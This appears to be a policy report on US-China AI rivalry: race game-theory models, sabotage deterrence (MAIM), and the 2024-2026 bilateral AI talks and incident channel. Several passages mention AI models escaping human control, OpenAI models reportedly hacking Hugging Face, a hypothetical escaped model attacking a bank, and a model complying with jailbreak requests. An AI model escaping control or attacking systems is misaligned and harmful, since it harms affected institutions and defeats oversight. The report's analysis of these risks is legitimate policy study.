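Obedient AI could remove some of these causes of decline. AI soldiers and officials need not defect or grow old, and AI surveillance could find opponents before they organised. Above all, a dominant country could forbid everyone else to develop advanced AI. Amadori and colleagues think that a leader who forcibly stopped all other AI programmes would make its position permanent, but they doubt that it would necessarily stay stable at home.

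Resources in space are another possible route to lasting control. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have an economy that no country limited to the earth could match. Forethought suggests that this could secure a country's existing dominance but might not create it.

A winning coalition could also split from within. If a hundred people had equal shares of the world economy, then by Davidson's reasoning 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, after which 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Some people who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together, and that a single country would be less likely to split because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

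"Indefinitely" is a very demanding standard. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Permanent rule requires the risk to keep falling towards zero. Sytsma, whose model produces enormous income gaps, explicitly does not claim that they would be permanent. Permanence is the least certain part of the argument because no historical case comes close to testing it.

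### What the conclusion cannot do without

The six premises are not equally important. Self-improving AI is the one that people discuss most, but the conclusion could survive without it if some other cause produced a large enough lead. The others are harder to replace:

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | The leader needs another source of a large lead, such as much greater investment |
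| Better AI quickly brings power | Rivals have time to catch up or build defences |
| The leader can defeat nuclear retaliation | The leader may be much richer, but it cannot impose its will on a nuclear rival |
| Rivals do not steal or intervene in time | The lead shrinks, or the leader loses the means to extend it |
| The leader controls its own AI | No country is in control |
| The leader can make its position permanent | A decisive advantage may last only a few years |

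A country that dominated the world economy would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. With 99 per cent of the world's output, it could spend far more than they could, including on missile defences. But North Korea has survived beside economies hundreds of times larger than its own, and a nuclear power that saw its influence fading might threaten war while it still could. Economic dominance would give the leader control only if it eventually used its wealth to make retaliation impossible, or if its rivals chose to submit.

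An argument can have six likely premises and still reach an unlikely conclusion. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, all six would hold only about 12 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the figure would be 53 per cent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and this calculation leaves out other ways to gain control and some ways to fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven hurdles for an American attempt to dominate AI, including keeping the technology from terrorists and avoiding war.

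On present evidence, a temporary lead already exists, but a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear rival is unlikely, though possible, unless AI progress becomes much faster than it is now. Lasting control is even less likely. The chance is still too large to ignore, because the harm to the losing countries would be immense and perhaps irreversible. A smaller lead could also bring a great deal of money and influence, which gives both governments reasons to compete even if neither expects to gain lasting control.

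## Would racing to advanced AI make either country safer?

Two countries can compete over AI without racing to build the most powerful version of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a government as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a government avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. Putting AI into more factories is also a form of competition, but it has no end point for one country to reach first.

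### The case for racing

American officials often describe AI policy as a race. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the US acquire AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

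The simplest argument for racing is that a country that holds back cannot make its rival do the same. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning them, and a government that trusted a similar promise about superintelligence might be unable to recover if the promise were broken. Quartz reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also argued in a January 2026 essay that the prize is so great that nobody can trust competitors to slow down, even if the risks are enormous. According to Semafor, he wants democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

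Supporters of racing also think an authoritarian winner would be much worse than a democratic one. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish others, which has limited how repressive they could be. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that powerful AI may remove this limit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who thought a lead of months could be decisive, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

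A lead could also give a country time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be far enough ahead that it could give up part of its lead, if necessary, "to get safety right". He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin, but one or two months would not. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. It fears that if the two countries were nearly level, companies would release models without enough testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

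Chinese developers' record on safety gives this argument some support. Anthropic says that only three of the 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and would profit from the restrictions it proposes, but it did not run the test.

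Some supporters add that slowing down would not help safety much, because researchers learn most about controlling powerful models by studying them, and may need AI's help to do it. If so, a pause in building better AI would also delay the research meant to make it safe.

### A model of two rivals cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how a race affects safety. In the model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

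A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if its rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is ahead by D and both teams know it. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, while losing is worth s × (1 − e). The follower therefore gains by cutting its safety whenever s is greater than D/e, so the leader has to keep its own safety no higher than D/e to stay ahead.

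With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Other values give:

| Chance of disaster (%) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Lead of 0.2 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Lead of 0.4 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

In the model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful, which supports Aschenbrenner on one point. But only the ratio of the lead to enmity matters, so a US policy that doubled both would leave the risk unchanged. Export controls might increase both, since they slow China's developers and persuade Chinese officials that the United States means to hold their country back.

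Adding teams raises the average chance of disaster in this version of the model. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, that chance is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. The United States and China each have several companies near the frontier, so a race between the two countries would involve more than two competitors. American companies would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry.

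These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and every bit of safety slows a team by the same amount. In practice, some safety work, such as training an AI system to follow instructions, also makes the product better, so developers have reason to do it even in a race.

Danger does not necessarily make competitors stop, either. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, finds that firms hold back because of how fast the risk grows as the technology advances, not how high it already is. Firms that already face a severe risk have less of a future to protect, so they lose less by adding a little more risk. A government that believed its rival had already put the world in great danger might likewise see little reason to hold back.

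### Does it help to know who is ahead?

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information could make a race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values as before, the average chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. The risk rises because a team that knows its rival is just behind will take fewer safety precautions to stay ahead.

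The highest score always wins in that model, but real research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a measure of decisiveness, m, which determines how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)). With a lead of 0.2, it is 55 per cent if m is 1 and 88 per cent if m is 10.

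In one model of such races, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a country's chances of winning. When capabilities are public, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, but rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. Openness is still less dangerous than a race in which each side knows only its own capability, unless the race is very decisive. In one example, openness becomes more dangerous when m, the measure of decisiveness, passes about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77 per cent chance of winning.

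Secrecy made the missile race of the 1950s worse. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a crash programme. By 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, it had 40, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. The United States had more than a thousand by 1965.

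Nobody knows how much of an advantage the winner of a race to superintelligence would gain, but governments' beliefs about this affect how they behave. If they expected a lead of a few months to bring only modest advantages, they would have less reason to neglect safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses a different model and similarly finds that a mutual pause becomes more stable if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if both countries moderately doubt that superintelligence is possible. Leaders who announce that the winner will take everything may therefore make a race more dangerous, whether or not they are right.

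Whether a longer lead increases safety also depends on what the country behind does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when countries deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the country behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile, a larger gap raises the risk, according to a summary of the result by Emery-Xu and colleagues. In their own model, the danger grows if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. That seems likely with AI, since the country in second place will go on building and using it.

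### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race also give reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power, and that governments know this. If both assumptions are true, an American project to build superintelligence would threaten China's survival, and China would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Losing control of such an AI would also be disastrous, and the AI would make a coup much easier for the few people in charge of it.

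Secrecy would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies could steal the results, the United States would gain little from its effort. If they could not steal them, China would have a stronger reason to use force. Beijing might hold off if it expected to win the race itself, but the race would then be too close for either country to spare time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the choice resembles Jervis's stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would prefer that neither raced, and would race only if it expected the other to. The following table compares their payoffs with two sets from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. One set represents the view of people who favour racing, and the other lowers the rewards of racing to reflect its dangers and the doubt that a winner could dominate the world. The last column shows how confident a government must be that its rival will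 hold back before holding back is its own best choice:

| Payoffs | Neither races | Only it races | Both race | Only its rival races | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adjusted | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty gives only a tie |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 11% |

The numbers are invented and only their order matters, but they show what the disagreement is about. As the middle row shows, lowering the rewards of racing does not by itself make restraint the better choice. A country must also do clearly better when neither side races than when it races alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would, because cooperation brings benefits such as shared safety research. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4 in the middle row, restraint would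 be the better choice for a government more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would also hold back.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing looks rational. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think these outcomes equally bad, they will build it. But the example leaves out how racing changes the odds. If haste raises the chance of losing control to 15 per cent, and China still has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first, the total risk of racing is 23.5 per cent (10 per cent plus 15 per cent of the remaining 90). Holding back, at 20 per cent, is then slightly safer.

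Supporters of racing can fairly reply that the argument works only if both governments see the danger. If Chinese leaders thought superintelligence would be easy to control, they would not share the preference for mutual restraint, and American caution would not change their minds. Washington might also race because it is unsure whether superintelligence would be decisive and wants insurance in case it is. The trap is weaker for a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of a decisive advantage than for one that is certain of it, though the same doubt lowers the expected reward for winning.

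The argument also does not apply to most ordinary competition. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead over China without a project to build superintelligence. In practice the two goals are hard to separate, because the same companies are pursuing both with the same chips.

### Being overtaken, starting a war and losing control

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race. The most obvious is losing it. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Staying out would make an American win even less likely if China races regardless, but American racing could also turn a cautious China into a determined competitor.

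Historians of arms races would expect a race to advanced AI to risk war. Rendall and his co-authors worry that it would push governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. AI capability is also harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so two rivals might each enter a crisis believing they would win. Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, which gives both countries another reason to fight over the island.

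A race might not lead to a deliberate attack. Most leaders would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they saw it, and they would be reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like an office full of computers. Rendall and his co-authors accept this, but point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The risk would be greatest if one country could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself very quickly.

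They regard losing control of AI as the new danger, and the worst, because it could end in human extinction. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton said he would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that leaders in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more to avoid defeat. Anyone who would rather be "dead than Red" would have an enmity above 1 in Armstrong's model.

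Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing reduces the time researchers have with each model. They are replying to the argument that racing could help with this danger if safety research depends on having the most powerful models. If developers would normally replace their best model after twelve months but a race cuts that to six, researchers have half as long to study it and use its help before they face something more capable. Many of the necessary precautions are also political, and better models alone won't get laws passed or settle what the loser of a race should do.

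A lead would give a country more time for precautions only if it chose to use the lead that way. Rendall and his co-authors observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. A government that is behind cannot tell whether its rival has paused for safety or is preparing the next advance, and the leader's companies lose money during a pause. With a lead of about six months, the United States could spend at most six months on extra precautions before China caught up. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports having a lead more than it supports racing, and it requires a government willing to give up that lead to take precautions.

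### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a race for dominance but also doubt that governments would keep to a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. They propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each country would know that if it tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished.

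The threatened country would start by spying on its rival and covertly sabotaging its work, for example by bribing an employee to corrupt the training data. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is the model for this kind of sabotage. If that failed, the country could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyber weapons and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

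Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the United States and China are already in this position, whether or not they recognise it, because data centres are much easier to damage than to protect. No country can reliably defend an above-ground building against hypersonic missiles. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and an insider could still sabotage it. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say in advance what they would do at each step, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

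The proposal is attractive because it doesn't depend on trust, and it might delay superintelligence long enough for safety research to catch up. Most of the objections arise because sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after an attack that nobody could miss.

The first difficulty is detection, because a rival can see a large data centre from space but not what its chips are doing. Suppose that one of a hundred large AI projects is a bid for superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies have a 90 per cent chance of identifying it but also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the others. On average they would suspect about six projects, each with only a 15 per cent chance of being the real one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that developers will learn to train powerful models with fewer chips, or with chips spread over many sites, which would make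 the threat harder to carry out over time.

Governments would also have to agree on what they are deterring. AI improves in steps, without a threshold as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion, and the model that discovers new drugs may also help design its successor. A government could threaten ordinary commerce by drawing the line too low, or may act too late if it draws the line too high. The threat works only if both governments already believe that superintelligence would be dangerous or decisive, because a leader who did not believe this would not expect an attack.

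The gravest objection to sabotaging a rival's AI project is that the conflict could escalate. Companies will strengthen their defences as the stakes rise, and cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wartime. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. The United States has much more compute than China and is more likely to build the project that others want to stop. To avoid escalation, American leaders would have to accept a Chinese attack on American soil without striking back hard, and it is hard to imagine any president promising that. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do it, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with.

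The threat of sabotage could still deter governments from the most reckless projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this strategy deserves more study but cannot say whether it carries a greater risk of nuclear war than a race would. The threat is probably more useful as a reason for both countries to accept inspections than as a plan that either would carry out.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

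Much of the case for racing depends on what China is doing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of them believe it and others may be exaggerating. Technology companies have an interest in a story that brings them subsidies and light regulation, much as the US Air Force had an interest in high estimates of the Soviet missile threat.

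Much of China's policy suggests that it is not racing to build superintelligence. Beijing's main AI programme, AI+, aims to spread AI through the economy and the state. Chinese companies have published many of their best models, which a government racing for a decisive weapon would be unlikely to allow. Researchers still move between the two countries. Beijing also delayed its own companies' purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would be strange if it wanted to reach superintelligence as soon as possible.

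Some Chinese companies also aim to build AGI or superintelligence. DeepSeek has said since its founding that AGI is its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as his company's goal in September 2025. Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also says that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models to themselves. Executives at those companies complain that they lack chips, which may partly explain their apparent restraint.

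Most of this evidence shows that China wants to be a leading AI power, which nobody disputes, but not that the government has organised its policy around reaching superintelligence first. Anthropic itself warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finishing line. Ó hÉigeartaigh seems right about the Chinese government and less right about some Chinese companies. However, his evidence is mostly public, so it might not reveal a secret programme, just as public evidence would not have revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

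The United States does not fully fit the idea of a race either. Its officials talk about winning one, but they have agreed to the sale of chips that would help China catch up. US companies come much closer to racing, mostly against each other. If Chinese leaders judge the United States by its speeches and its companies' spending, they may decide they have to race as well.

### Keeping the choice open

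Neither government has to choose now between racing and stopping. Some precautions would be useful either way. Better security at AI companies would keep rivals from stealing the leading country's technology and terrorists from getting dangerous models, though it would make deterrence by sabotage harder. Better intelligence about the other country's projects would reduce the chance of repeating the "missile gap" mistake, when the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force. Sharing safety research that has no military use would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it.

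The most valuable preparation may be making sure that a project can be stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that testing a model for dangerous behaviour achieves little if its developer is not in a position to act on the result. A government could prepare by deciding in advance who has the authority to halt a project and what evidence would justify halting it.

Waiting is risky because a country that starts late may not catch up. The United States can wait more safely than China, since it has far more compute and is already ahead. It would have a strong case for racing if it learned that China was certain to race regardless, and if it had good reason to think it could control what it built. Neither condition holds today. Starting an open race would be even riskier for China, which is behind and has a smaller nuclear arsenal, because it would give Washington a reason to use its compute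 advantage to move faster.

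## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI?

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, and to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US government says they have also agreed that people must be involved in other major military decisions. Nothing they have agreed limits what either country may build.

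### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two officials who specialised in technology led the American delegation, while the head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese one. Beijing may have seen the meeting more as part of its wider relationship with Washington than as a technical exchange.

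Each government published its own account of the meeting. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese account, translated by the blog Geopolitechs, said that the United Nations should take the leading role in governing AI, and that China had expressed "a stern stance" on American restrictions. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) notes that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement. The Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

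Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

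The Lima statement required little of either government. The United States had already adopted the same rule for itself in 2022, and neither country was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The statement covers the decision to fire but not the software that detects an attack or recommends a response. A president with only minutes to decide might simply follow the software's recommendation.

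### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability. The US Treasury was helping the country's 11 largest banks fix weaknesses in their software, which may partly explain why the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the talks. He said the two countries were discussing guardrails, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also said he did not think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead.

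The two governments then gave different accounts of the summit. The White House fact sheet covered aircraft, beef and poultry but did not mention AI. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, several sources told Reuters that the talks would take place in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

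Officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York a few days before Xi's state visit (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent proposed to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. In public, Trump sounded much less interested in new arrangements. On the morning of 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

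Both governments published the results on 26 September. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose passages on AI appear in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese text is a list of eight "deliverables and understandings" from China's foreign ministry. The two texts match closely, with a few differences:

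| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence", which it says both leaders agreed to use | "AI" throughout |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. If the channel covered only superintelligence in the usual, stricter sense, the two governments would have nothing to report through it yet. The Chinese wording avoids that problem.

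The missing definition is a bigger difficulty. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments might disagree, for example, about whether the channel covers an incident like the one in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. American officials might say that this did not threaten national security, while Chinese officials might say that they want to hear about any model attacking another company.

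The two governments had very little time in September, so they left the specific questions for November, according to a person close to the Chinese negotiators. The person is cited in *What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary lists what the negotiators should settle: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents each country must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. It also calls for more countries to be included in AI discussions.

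### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not offer to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

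Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then told NBC that they both thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" on AI. But he said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he also said the agreement covered only "major military actions". The narrower version might affect almost nothing that either military plans to do, while the broader one would affect systems that both want, such as defences that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person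 could react.

The Chinese account neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or guardrails, and it says that Xi called for human control, not that the two leaders agreed to it. The only source for the military agreement so far is one American official, though China may still confirm it.

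It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, and referred the reporter to the department in charge (Wallstreetcn). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation there as the promised exchange. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session between their experts that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

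### What each government rules out

The Trump administration is willing to talk about AI but not to accept international rules for it. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump has been just as reluctant to regulate AI at home. In September he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), which suggests he would rather prosecute people who misuse AI than restrict its development. On the day he told NBC about minimum guardrails, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he would not allow strong rules on AI.

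China says it wants global rules made through the United Nations. A foreign ministry spokesman repeated this on 28 September and welcomed further talks with Washington, according to Xinhua. This position requires little of China while the United States refuses such rules, and it appeals to countries that fear dependence on a few American companies.

Beijing's main complaint is about chips. It protested in Geneva in 2024 against American restrictions, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September 2026. The United States instead tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. It also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that countries should not form "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, according to China News Service. China has good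 reason to connect chips with limits on AI, because a limit that left the American advantage in compute untouched would be easier for Washington to accept than for Beijing. Bessent would probably reply that chips are a separate matter.

Chinese officials have also begun to express more concern about losing control of AI. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

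The essay matters because mutual restraint makes sense only if both governments see the danger. It shows which views officials can safely express, but it does not commit the government to anything, and it helps China present itself as the more responsible power. Restrictions on China's own AI companies would be stronger evidence of concern, because China would have to give something up.

Trump may have been partly right that China shares his position. The two governments talk about AI very differently, but neither is known to have proposed to the other a limit on how powerful models may become.

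### What the commitments require

None of these agreements is a treaty, and none has legal force. Political commitments can still work, as long as each government can tell whether the other is keeping them:

| Commitment | Announced by | What would clearly break it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both | Letting a machine order a launch |
| Regular dialogue, September 2026 | Both | Refusing to meet |
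| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both | Never setting it up |
| Human involvement in major military actions, November 2026 | The United States | Unclear, because "major" and "involved" have no definition |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Trump | Nothing, because the phrase has no content yet |

Only the promises to hold talks and set up a channel are easy to check. A government could secretly break the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, since its rival cannot inspect the software in its command centres. But the commitment will probably last, because no leader wants to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

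Earlier agreements between rivals were much more specific. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea named the manoeuvres it banned. The June 1963 memorandum setting up the hotline between Washington and Moscow specified the cable route, the backup radio link and the kind of equipment at each end.

A communication channel is also useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China then refused the American defence secretary's request to speak to his counterpart, although the two defence ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008. Chinese officials have tended to withhold such contact when they are angry, which is when American officials think it is most needed. In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and its terms may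 show whether that difference has narrowed.

Governments would also have more reason to report some incidents than others. Suppose an American model escapes its developer's control and attacks a Chinese bank, and a warning would cut the chance that Beijing blames the US government and retaliates from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. If retaliation would do the United States 100 units of harm, the warning prevents 25 units of expected harm, so Washington should send it even if the embarrassment and lost secrets do 10 units of harm. If the model instead escapes but does no damage abroad, and the chance of retaliation is only 2 per cent, a warning would prevent at most 2 units of expected harm. That is less than the 10 units of harm from reporting, so Washington would stay silent.

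The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the two governments would use the channel to report attacks that cross borders and would share little about near misses inside AI companies. The other side would often learn more from those near misses about how models get out of control. To learn about them, the two governments would need a duty to report that applies whether or not each thinks reporting is in its own interest.

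### A first step, a substitute or a bargaining tactic?

Supporters of the talks see them as the start of something larger. Analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that the September summit brought no major breakthrough but created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that month that governments could begin with small agreements every country would accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They could then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system.

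The two governments have made some progress in this direction. In May they agreed to talk, in September they agreed on a format and a channel, and in November they may have agreed on a principle for military AI. China's commerce ministry announced a first dialogue in September 2026, but Chinese officials had also called the 2024 Geneva meeting the first government dialogue on AI. Little from that earlier dialogue except the statement on nuclear weapons had survived the change of president in Washington.

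Sceptics think the talks take the place of real restraint, since a dialogue can let both governments appear to be dealing with the danger while their companies carry on as before. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, wrote before the September summit that the May discussions had led to nothing signed. The criticism is fair about the results so far, but there is no sign that either government would have restrained its companies without the talks. The greater risk is that the talks relieve public pressure for stronger measures later.

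People in each country also suspect the other of using the talks to gain an advantage. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, and that they expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway. Bessent, by contrast, had said that China was talking because America was ahead, and that the United States would write its own best practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world". Some American critics fear that Washington will give up chip controls in return for vague promises about safety.

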